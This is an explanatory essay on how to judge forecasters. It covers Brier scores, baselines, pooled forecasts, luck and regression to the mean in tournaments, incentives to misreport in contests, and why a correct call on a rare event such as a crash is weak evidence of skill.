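# Averaging Forecasts Across Many Forecasters Instead of Judging by One Forecaster's Record

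## What a forecast record measures and what a baseline is for

A forecast is a statement about something whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as who will win an election, whether house prices will fall, or how many people will catch flu next winter. Someone who has to act on forecasts usually has several to choose from. They can follow the forecaster with the best record, or they can combine many people's forecasts into a *pooled forecast*, most simply by averaging them. Researchers have compared the two approaches on real questions using forecasting tournaments, in which many people put probabilities on the same events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known.

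Outside tournaments, the argument usually starts after a surprise such as a crash or a war, when somebody turns up who said it would happen. Some people conclude that this person deserves a hearing about the next crash, and others conclude, more broadly, that a sharp enough observer can see such things coming. When the investor Michael Burry warned of a bubble in AI, Fortune (2025) introduced him as famous for his prescience about the 2008 housing collapse. A week later The Irish Times, in *AI bubble?* (2025), reviewed more of his calls. It credited him with betting against technology shares in the dot-com bust and with flagging the GameStop frenzy of 2021, but its headline was that his bold calls often miss the mark. Both articles rely on calls that somebody happened to remember, so a reader can't tell which portrait is fairer. Settling that would take Burry's *track record*, meaning the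 scores of all the forecasts he made that can now be checked, including the forgotten ones.

Burry also gets attention because of 2008. Someone who picks forecasters to study because events proved them right is *selecting on the outcome*, and will find impressive foresight even if there is little of it. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this point against Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. By Karnofsky's account, Cowen asked how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future, and told him not to "select on those who are famous because they got some big things right". The demand is fair but hard to meet, since people remember old predictions largely for being right about something big. Karnofsky responded by commissioning a count of predictions by writers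 who were famous for their fiction. Meeting Cowen's demand requires a way of scoring forecasts and something to compare the scores with.

### Scoring a probability

A *point forecast* names a single outcome or number, such as rain tomorrow or 3% inflation. A *probability forecast* states how likely an outcome is, such as a 70% chance of rain. Point forecasts are easy to mark, but they don't show how sure the forecaster was. Someone who leans slightly towards rain and someone who is certain of it both forecast rain. Probability forecasts keep that information, but a single outcome can't prove one right or wrong unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%, because a 70% chance of rain allows for both rain and dry weather.

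The usual way round this comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried that forecasters would learn to play whatever system their employers used to grade them, and would stop reporting what they really thought. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a rule that gives them no reason to. In its modern form, for a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

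Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose the real chance of rain is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.09 on the seven days in ten when it rains and 0.49 on the other three, for an average of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the average to 0.25, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* points out that the unsquared gap isn't proper, because it would favour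 extreme forecasts of 0 or 1.

More generally, if the true chance of an event is *t* and the forecaster says *p*, the Brier score will average

*t*(1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)²

The first part comes from the event itself and would remain even if the forecaster knew the exact chance. The second part is the forecaster's error. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) works through a version of this split, with an extra term for the luck of how the event turned out. Nobody ever observes *t*, so a single score can't be separated into the two parts.

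Published scores may not use the scale above. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the range. MacKay flips the sign, so that higher is better. Some tournaments instead use the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This rule penalizes confident misses much more heavily, and a forecaster who says 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

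### Why one score means little

A forecaster who says 90% gets an excellent score of 0.01 if the event happens, even if the true chance was 50% and the forecast was badly overconfident. Averaging scores over many questions helps, but it takes more questions than people tend to expect. When the forecasting site Metaculus tried ranking users by their average score relative to other users, the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky.

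Even a Brier score averaged over many questions is hard to interpret. Superforecasters (people who finished in about the top 2% of a large tournament or were later picked by a similar standard) score 0.086 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds ask in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* whether that is good, since the unit is squared probability, which means nothing to most people. One reference point, from the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, is a forecaster who answers 50% to every question and so always scores exactly 0.25. Lower scores are better, so 0.086 is a large improvement on that.

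The superforecasters' 0.086 is not necessarily better than someone else's 0.12, or worse than someone else's 0.01, because a Brier score also depends on how easy the questions are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. Someone who knows nothing about the cardinals can say 1% every time and get an average Brier score of 0.0099, about a ninth of the superforecasters' figure. A much better-informed forecaster, who gives 10% to each of five front-runners (including the eventual pope) and 0.5% to everyone else, gets 0.0085. Both scores are low almost entirely because of the *t*(1 − *t*) part, which is small here because the answer to 99 of the 100 questions is "no".

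The superforecasters' own results show the same thing on real questions. ForecastBench has two kinds of question, weighted equally: questions about regular data series, such as interest rates and temperatures, and questions about world events taken from forecasting platforms. Good Judgment, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, puts the superforecasters' score on the platform questions at roughly 0.039, less than half their overall figure, so they must have scored about 0.13 on the data series. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and has a stake in which number people quote, but the gap itself isn't suspicious. Both scores come from the same people in one mid-2024 study, and their score depends heavily on the kind of question.

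The mix of questions can distort a comparison even between two people who answered the same ones. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin-flips and half concern rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-flips, and averages about 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better, lower score, but if the rare events are disasters, people relying on the forecasts may well prefer the first.

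Outside experiments, people mostly choose their own questions. *An IRT forecasting model*, which borrows its method from the statistics of exam marking, notes that a mean Brier score can rise or fall with the events a person chose to forecast. For example, a pundit who forecasts only safe seats will look like a good election forecaster.

One common fix is to divide a score by what a simple baseline method would have scored on the same questions, which gives a *skill score*. This helps, but not enough to make results from different places comparable. Take two towns, as MacKay does, one where it rains on half of all days and one where it rains on one day in ten. Stating the local frequency every day gives an average Brier score of 0.25 in the wet town and 0.09 in the dry one. If a forecaster's probabilities are off by ten percentage points, the score is worse by 0.01 in either town. That is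 4% of the baseline score in the wet town and 11% in the dry one, so the same error looks nearly three times as bad in the dry town. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments with different sets of events. Comparisons are sound when the forecasters answered the same questions, preferably at about the same time.

### What a forecaster has to beat

The lazy method in the two towns is a *baseline*, a standard against which to compare the accuracy of a forecaster or another method. Brier's original paper used one in an example where a forecaster gave probabilities of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. The forecaster's score, halved to match the modern scale, was about 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster could evidently tell wet days from dry ones. Brier also saw that this comparison is a little unfair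 to the forecaster, because nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times in ten. A baseline should be a method someone could have used at the time. For example, someone working from climate records might have said 20% every time, which would have scored 0.22.

A baseline also shows where a good score came from. In Kolassa's example, a forecaster makes 64 predictions, 30 of the events happen, and the average Brier score is 0.199. Stating the overall frequency every time would have scored 0.249, which measures only how hard the questions were. Separating likelier events from less likely ones improved the forecaster's score by 0.061, but events did not happen as often as the stated probabilities implied, which worsened it by 0.012.

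### Two questions, and a baseline for each

Which baseline to use depends on the question, and people who argue about forecasters' records are often asking two different ones.

*How accurate are forecasts of this kind in general?* Cowen asked this question, which helps someone decide whether predictions about technology thirty years out, for example, deserve any attention. To answer it, a researcher needs to choose a group of forecasters without looking at their results and include all of their forecasts that can be checked.

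Someone choosing between forecasts for a current decision can sensibly favour people who have done well, so far as past accuracy carries over to new questions. Whose forecast to use now is a different question from whether an event can be foreseen, but it's easy to confuse the two. A writer might cite Burry's call on housing as proof that crashes are foreseeable and, a paragraph later, as a reason to sell AI shares.

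The natural yardstick for the general question is the *typical-forecaster score*, which is the average of the group members' individual scores. It equals the score one would get, on average, by picking a member at random. For the question of whose forecast to use, the yardstick is the score of the pooled forecast, which is the average of the members' forecasts.

The typical forecaster's score differs from the pooled forecast's score. Suppose one person says 90%, another says 50%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, so the typical-forecaster score is 0.13. Their pooled forecast is 70%, which scores 0.09. If the event does not happen, the typical-forecaster score is 0.53 and the pooled forecast scores 0.49. The pool does better either way. It can never do worse than the typical member under the Brier score, a proper score, because that score squares each forecast's error.

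The pooled forecast is the right baseline for judging a favourite forecaster because it is nearly always available. Anyone with several forecasts can average them in a few seconds, without knowing which is best. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, justify combining models of COVID-19 deaths on the grounds that it was hard to know which would turn out most accurate. An expert who beats most other experts has perhaps shown real ability, but a client who could have had the average of all the experts' forecasts for free may still be worse off for listening to that one.

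The opposite mistake is to treat a pooled forecast's score as a measure of how well individuals forecast. A crowd's average can be quite accurate even when hardly anyone in the crowd is. If someone reads that "forecasters" did well on one set of questions and then trusts a single forecaster on the next set, they are assuming that forecaster is as accurate as the group, which may not be true.

Different baselines are in everyday use. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, the site's Peer score compares each prediction with all the others on the same question, so a score of zero means average performance among the people who answered. The site's Baseline score compares the forecaster with chance. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses one peer measure and another that subtracts the Brier score of a small crowd, which is the median of the preceding 11 forecasts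 by different people. A forecaster could do well on the peer measure and poorly on the crowd measure without contradiction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly, so the algorithms were hard to beat. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, and it did not beat the trend line. These results are rather discouraging about how well people forecast such things, but someone who needed a number to act on, and had only the participants'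 forecasts, should still have taken the median.

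## How picking the best record out of many rewards luck

Suppose 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and the chance that at least one person does so is about 62%. About eleven people will get nine or more right. The top scorer will have a remarkable record but will probably get about five of the next ten questions right, like everyone else.

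Real forecasters do differ in *skill*, the part of a score that would recur on new questions. The rest of the score is *luck*. The forecaster with the best record out of many tends to have had a good deal of luck, and may not be very skilled. How bad this problem is depends mostly on how many questions the forecasters answered, how many forecasters there were, and how much they differ in skill.

### How much luck a score contains

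In the long run, a Brier score averages out to unavoidable randomness plus the forecaster's own error. On any one question it also has a third part, which depends on the outcome *y* as well as on the true chance *t* and the forecast *p*:

(*p* − *y*)² = *t*(1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)² + (1 − 2*p*)(*y* − *t*)

The third part is luck. It averages to zero in the long run, but on a single question it can easily be much larger than the error. If an event has a true chance of 50% and a forecaster says 60%, the randomness contributes 0.25 to the score and the error only 0.01. Luck then lowers the score by 0.10 if the event happens and raises it by 0.10 if it doesn't, which is ten times the effect of the error.

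MacKay uses these numbers to work out how long skill takes to show. He compares a forecaster who is always ten points off with an imaginary "savant" who knows the true probabilities. If every event has a 50% chance, the savant always says 50% and scores exactly 0.25. The other forecaster says 40% or 60%, averages 0.26 in the long run, and beats the savant over 100 questions if more than 55 events go the way they leaned. That happens about 16% of the time, and the equivalent over 400 questions happens about 2% of the time. A pundit who makes ten checkable forecasts a year would need forty years to make 400.

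Real forecasters can't be checked against a savant, so MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two of them. If their probabilities typically differ by *δ*, luck will move the gap between their average scores over *N* questions by about *δ*/√*N* at most. If they typically differ by ten percentage points and answer 100 questions, that is 0.01. A lead starts to suggest a real difference in skill at about twice this size, or 0.02.

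MacKay won his mathematics department's forecasting contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002. The runner-up, his head of department, had simply submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that he probably got lucky. He also estimates that, for the top 15 to 20 entrants, the ranks based on their scores were accurate only to within three to five places either way.

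### Why the best forecaster often loses

The 0.02 rule is for two forecasters chosen before anyone has seen their scores, but in a large contest people single out the winner after seeing the scores. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, studied this case with simulations in which he set the true probabilities. He used 100 questions, ten each with true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. On each question, a contestant with an error of 0.1 gave a probability ten percentage points too high or too low, at random, but never below 0% or above 100%.

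In one-on-one contests, the more accurate contestant usually won. A contestant with an error of 0.10 beat one with an error of 0.15 in 78% of contests, and one with an error of 0.20 in 92%. Aldous then entered 300 contestants at once, with errors spaced evenly from 0 to 0.3. The most accurate contestants never won, and the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate, whose forecasts were off by about ten percentage points on every question.

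The best forecasters in a contest can lose to someone who ranks around 100th in skill. The best all give nearly the true probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Those around 100th are wrong in many different ways. They do worse on average, but there are a lot of them, and some will happen to have leaned the right way on most of the questions.

Aldous gives rough numbers for a contest of 100 questions in which every event has a true chance of 50% and the lowest total score wins. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. Contestants with an error of 0.1 average 26, and luck typically moves their total by about 1. Those with an error of 0.2 average 29, and luck typically moves their total by about 2. In a field of 300, a few people will be around three times as lucky as is typical, which brings either kind of contestant down to about 23. The perfect forecaster loses to them because a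 forecast of 50% gets the same score whatever happens, so luck can't lower it.

The upside-down result occurs only when some contestants are almost perfect. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 0.05–0.35, then 0.1–0.4, then 0.15–0.45, the more accurate contestants soon became the likelier winners. Even so, the winners and the top ten finishers ranked much lower in underlying accuracy than intuition suggests. I don't expect real forecasters to be within a percentage point or two of the truth on hard questions about politics or war, so these later versions are probably the better guide. In them, winning is evidence of skill, but weaker evidence than most people would assume.

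Aldous acknowledges that his model is simple, and thinks its most serious flaw is that it assumes contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read much the same news, so most of them are likely to be wrong in the same direction on a given question. A field of 300 may then contain far fewer than 300 separate chances to get lucky, which should help the best forecasters. But a whole group with the same bias can also rise in the rankings together. In one variant of the model, half the contestants overestimated the probabilities and half underestimated them. When unusually many or few of the events happened, some of the more biased contestants did better than the accurate ones.

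### How much of a lead to expect again

Someone looking at a winner's score wants to know how much of it will last. People who mark exams have the same problem with a candidate's score, and they have a standard formula for it. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, sets out the version that Kelley published in 1947. Applied to forecasters, it is:

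expected skill = group mean + reliability × (score − group mean)

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill:

reliability = (spread of skill)² / [(spread of skill)² + (spread of luck)²]

Both spreads are standard deviations, which measure the typical distance from the average. If reliability is 0, the scores are all luck and the best guess of everyone's skill is the group mean, while at 1 the best guess is each forecaster's own score.

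Suppose that in a contest of 100 questions skill has a spread of 0.01 and luck a spread of 0.02. Reliability is then 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.0004), or 0.2. If the group averages 0.20 and the winner scores 0.15, the winner leads by 0.05. The expected lead on new questions is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, so the best guess for the winner's next score is 0.19. A lead of 0.05 is about what we would expect from the best of fifty such forecasters.

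This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score nearer the average next time. The winner had good luck the first time and will probably have ordinary luck the next, so their score can fall even if they haven't become lazy or overconfident. The people at the bottom will tend to improve for the same reason.

More questions help, because luck averages out and skill doesn't. If the spread of skill stays at 0.01, the example works out like this:

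| Questions answered | Spread of luck | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | 0.80 |

So a forecaster who leads by 0.10 after 25 questions has an expected lead of about 0.006, while one who leads by 0.03 after 400 has an expected lead of 0.015, which makes the second the better choice. If everyone in the group has answered the same questions, the formula shrinks the gaps between them but doesn't change their order.

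The formula has weaknesses. It assumes that expected skill rises in a straight line with the score. It will also underrate someone who is truly exceptional, because it pulls every high performer towards the average. And, as Brennan points out, it gives a person a separate estimate for each group they belong to. For example, an economist might score 0.14 in a public contest where the overall average is 0.22 and the economists' average is 0.18. With a reliability of 0.2, the formula predicts a score of 0.204 using the overall average and 0.172 using the economists' average. I'd generally use the narrower group, provided somebody defined it before seeing the scores and it's large enough to have a meaningful average.

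One can estimate the reliability of forecasters' scores by testing the same people on two comparable sets of questions and correlating the two sets of scores. Researchers have done this for real forecasters and found a correlation well above zero, so past scores carry some information.

Another way to raise reliability is to score people against something less noisy than the outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who sensibly said 6% gets a terrible score. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose scoring each person against the average forecast of the most accurate of the other contestants, which in this example might be 4%. They tested this on the 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. They repeatedly scored everyone on 5 to 40 of the questions, and the new scores predicted people's Brier scores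 on ten other questions better than their Brier scores on the first set did. Averaging about the top 5% of forecasters worked best, though the exact share made little difference.

The method still uses outcomes to identify the most accurate forecasters, so its scores don't depend only on agreement with others. But if those forecasters all make the same mistake on a question, someone who avoids it will get a worse score for being right. I'd trust the method more on a mixed set of questions than on a set where every answer depends on one big uncertainty.

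### Choosing from a long list

The same problem arises in decision analysis when choosing between projects. An executive who estimates the value of several investments and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be much too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the problem and showed that the expected disappointment can be substantial.

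The curse gets worse as the number of options grows. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation for options that are all equally good. With three options, the best-looking one will seem better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of the errors, on average. With thirty, the gap is about two standard deviations. If thirty forecasters are equally skilled and luck changes their scores with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them will appear to beat the group's average by about 0.04. The curse matters less when the options differ a lot in quality, because the best-looking one is then more likely to be good.

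Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", which means combining each estimate with what one knew beforehand about options of that kind. This pulls the high estimates down. The shrinkage formula does the same for forecasters, with the group mean as the prior knowledge. It doesn't need to include the number of candidates. A larger field produces a larger winning lead, and cutting every lead by the same proportion takes more off a larger one. This only works if the reliability and the group mean are about right, so someone who sets the reliability too high for a favourite forecaster will still expect too much of that forecaster.

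A significance test has no such correction built in, so anyone who runs many of them has to add one. A 2026 dispute over AI forecasting is a good example. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, and named a system, Cassi, that had ranked above them on questions from forecasting platforms. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' scores were a snapshot from July 2024, when they had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, instead asked whether any of 527 entries had beaten the market price on those questions. That price is a kind of pooled forecast, since it reflects many people's views.

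After a standard correction for running so many tests, 442 of the 527 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The comparison was slightly harsh on the entries, because Dominus used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price supplied with the questions was ten days older. But the older price was only a little less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077 for the newer one.

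Without the correction, two entries beat the market: Cassi, by 0.022, and the superforecasters' median forecast, by 0.017. Dominus calculates how many entries would do this by luck alone. Before the correction, 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, which leaves 90 that might have been exactly as good. Each of those had a 2.5% chance of passing the test by luck, so about two would be expected to pass.

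Dominus nevertheless thinks it fair to take these two results at face value, because others had named both entries weeks earlier. Someone who picks a forecaster before testing them runs only one test, so they don't need to correct for the other 526. I think this defence works for the superforecasters but not for Cassi. The superforecasters had earned their title elsewhere and were in the benchmark as its human standard. Cassi attracted attention because it ranked high on this leaderboard, so luck may have helped get it named. Even the superforecasters' result is shaky, since it comes from 57 questions and their true lead could plausibly be as small as 0.002. New questions would be a much better test of both.

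### Prizes for coming first

So far I have assumed that forecasters report what they believe. Doing so gives them the best expected Brier score, but someone who wants to come first may do better by lying. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two people, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance and another who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first says 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

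Some forecasters choose their entries to improve their chance of placing well in a contest. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. Witkowski and colleagues recount that he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, also admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one.

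Distorting forecasts improves a forecaster's chance of placing near the top most when a contest has few questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster against 30 others in a contest with five questions. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and could raise this to 17.3% by distorting two of the five forecasts. With about ten questions, distorting any one forecast helped much less.

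However many questions a contest has, the best forecaster can have a reason to *hedge*, which means giving more moderate probabilities than they believe in order to protect their chance of winning. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) showed this, though many people in the field had assumed that a long enough contest would remove the problem. MacKay hedged in his World Cup contest. He was in the lead with a few matches to go, so he switched to more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. People just behind the leader have the opposite incentive, to make bolder forecasts. However, Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about the events and about which of them is better.

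Picking the best record rewards luck even more when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine testing AI forecasters in September 2024 on questions about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on who won the presidential election. An honest forecaster would allow for either result, but one who treated the election as settled would have about a 50% chance of doing extremely well.

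Suppose the answer to every question on a leaderboard depends only on who wins the election, and each side has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a side and puts 90% on every answer that would follow from that side winning scores either 0.01 or 0.81, for an average of 0.41, which is far worse. But if ten gamblers enter and five pick each side, five of them will beat every honest forecaster whoever wins the election.

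If developers test many AI models with different biases, the top one is likely to be overconfident and to have been right about the outcome that mattered, even if no model was trying to win. Paleka and colleagues said in 2025 that it was unclear whether this affected models of the time much, because those models weren't very consistent from one question to the next. Human commentators can gamble in a similar way by boldly predicting a rare event in the hope of becoming famous for it.

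Contest organisers can't remove the incentive to misreport just by changing the scoring rule. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty strictly the best policy unless it picks the winner partly at random. They therefore propose a lottery for each event, in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. The prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty is then the best policy, so long as forecasters don't think that one event affects another. But the lotteries add luck, so the contest needs many more questions to find the best forecaster. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used the method.

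Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecasts have to start from different dates and cover different events, so that any one election affects the results in only one period. A gambler who guessed right about one election would have to guess right about the next one too to do well in both periods.

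## Why one correct call on a surprising event is weak evidence

A contest at least scores everyone on the same questions, but when someone becomes famous for predicting a crash, hardly anyone checks what they said in the years without one.

### Who is left after a crash

Suppose 100 economists announce every January whether the stock market will crash that year. Ten of them predict a crash every time. The other 90 are careful and seldom predict one, and when a crash does come, 5% of them will have called it. One year the market crashes. All ten alarmists were right, and so were 4.5 of the careful economists, on average. The alarmists' share of the people who called it is

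10 / (10 + 4.5) = 0.69

So about 69% of the successful forecasters are alarmists, though alarmists make up only 10% of the profession. Because they would have predicted the same thing whatever the market was doing, their success doesn't help predict next year.

Looking only at people who predicted the crash is selection on the outcome, and most of those who predict rare events are people who predict them often. The problem gets worse as the event gets harder to foresee. If 20% of the careful economists had seen the crash coming, alarmists would make up 36% of those who predicted it, but if only 1% had, alarmists would make up 92%. Correct predictions of the most surprising events, which earn the most fame, can therefore be the weakest evidence of skill.

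Calling a second crash doesn't help identify the careful economists either. If their chances of calling each crash are independent, alarmists make up 98% of those who call two in a row.

A forecaster who predicts a crash every year scores well when one happens but poorly over many years. Suppose crashes come one year in ten, and each January an alarmist puts the chance of a crash at 90% while a colleague puts it at 10%. In the long run, the alarmist's Brier score averages 0.73 and the colleague's 0.09, where lower is better. However, people remember the year of the crash, when the alarmist scores 0.01 and the colleague 0.81.

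Business writing has the same problem. *Success Stories Cause False Beliefs About Success* points out that a feature shared by successful companies may be just as common among failed ones, which business books leave out. In its experiment, hand-picked successes influenced people's bets even when those people admitted the examples were biased.

### Overreaction and the economists' survey

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) concluded from a formal model that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment, even among people who respond to evidence. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are so rare that someone who weighs all the available information will seldom predict one. People who overreact to a striking piece of news predict them more often, and so get more of them right.

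A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Two managers forecast the sales of new products. Sales have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each product, the managers see a signal, such as a market test, equal to the true sales figure plus random noise with the same standard deviation. Half the variation in the signal is noise, so the best forecast is half the signal. The careful manager forecasts that, and the other forecasts the full signal. About one product in 44 is a "big hit", meaning it sells more than two standard deviations above average.

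| | Careful manager | Overreacting manager |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of big hits that the manager predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of predicted big hits that came true | 61% | 18% |

The overreacting manager predicts ten times as many of the big hits but has twice the average squared error. Anyone who judges the two managers only by the big hits will promote the less accurate one.

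Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, with results consistent with the model. According to the summary accompanying Denrell's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), people whose wild predictions had come true were the worst forecasters on average, though others remembered them for their successes.

Denrell and Fang looked for evidence from professionals in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) reports that they used predictions by about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction, and compared each economist's success at calling these outcomes with their accuracy on all forecasts. Economists who were better at extreme calls tended to have larger average errors,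 with a correlation of 0.53. The analyst with the largest number and highest proportion of correct extreme calls got six right but had the worst overall record in the survey. This analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists.

Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the outcome in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few to predict high inflation, and attributed the forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

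The study covers only three years, and the economists were all forecasting the same few turns in one economy, so the data contain far fewer independent surprises than forecasts. Its definition of "extreme" also includes modest surprises. If the average forecast for inflation is 2%, an outcome of 2.4% qualifies. Percentage errors also become very large when the true figure is small. Someone who forecasts an interest rate of 1.5% when it turns out to be 1% has missed by 50%.

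A hostile critic on the blog Daily Speculations, who reports the correlation of 0.53, objects to both the short period and the measure. Anyone who often strays far from the average, the critic argues, will naturally have both more extreme hits and larger errors. That is true, but it is close to the paper's own point that hits are poor evidence of insight if straying from the average is enough to produce them. The objection weakens the claim that these economists had bad judgment, because some of them may have exaggerated on purpose to come first in the newspaper's rankings. A client who relied on their forecasts would have lost out whether they had exaggerated or judged badly.

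### The forecaster's dilemma

If the public checks forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster can do well by always predicting disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and demonstrated it with a simulation. They drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance came from something a good forecaster could know beforehand, and the rest was chance. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known beforehand. The "unconditional" forecaster predicted 0 every time. The "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast, a large bias with no justification.

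| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist does about ten times worse than the perfect forecaster over all the outcomes, but does better on the highest 5%. Those outcomes average about 2.1, mostly by chance. The perfect forecaster can foresee only a third of the rise, so the perfect forecasts for them average about 0.7. The extremist's forecasts average about 3.2, which is slightly closer to the outcomes.

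The extremist has an advantage only when chance plays a large part in the outcomes. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes much more predictable, the perfect forecaster won on the extreme cases too. Judging astronomers only on eclipses would therefore do them little harm, because eclipses are highly predictable. Lerch and colleagues suggest that the dilemma matters in economics and earthquake prediction.

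Lerch and colleagues also found this effect in real data when they compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. A flexible model that let the economy's behaviour and volatility change over time did best over all quarters, but a simpler model with constant volatility beat it when they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth. Scoring only the quarters with the highest inflation gave an even odder result, as all four models then seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

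Forecasters can be punished severely for missing a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015. A seismologist who had predicted an earthquake every week would not have been blamed for failing to warn the public, even if the warnings were useless.

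Keeping all the forecasts but giving the disasters extra weight fails too. If the weight depends on what happened, the Brier score and other proper scores stop being proper, and forecasters do best by overstating the chance of disaster. If only disasters count, the best strategy is to always forecast a 100% chance of disaster.

Lerch and colleagues argue that the only real remedy is to score every case. Someone who cares mostly about disasters can still choose questions about them, as long as forecasters answer those questions every time. Each quarter, for example, a forecaster could state the chance that growth will fall below 0.1% and get a Brier score whether or not it does. In the simulation, scores of this kind ranked the perfect forecaster above the extremist again. But Lerch and colleagues found that these scores were generally little better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts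 from bad. If the threshold is so extreme that nothing crosses it during the test, the best score goes to whoever gave the disaster the lowest probability, even if the danger was real.

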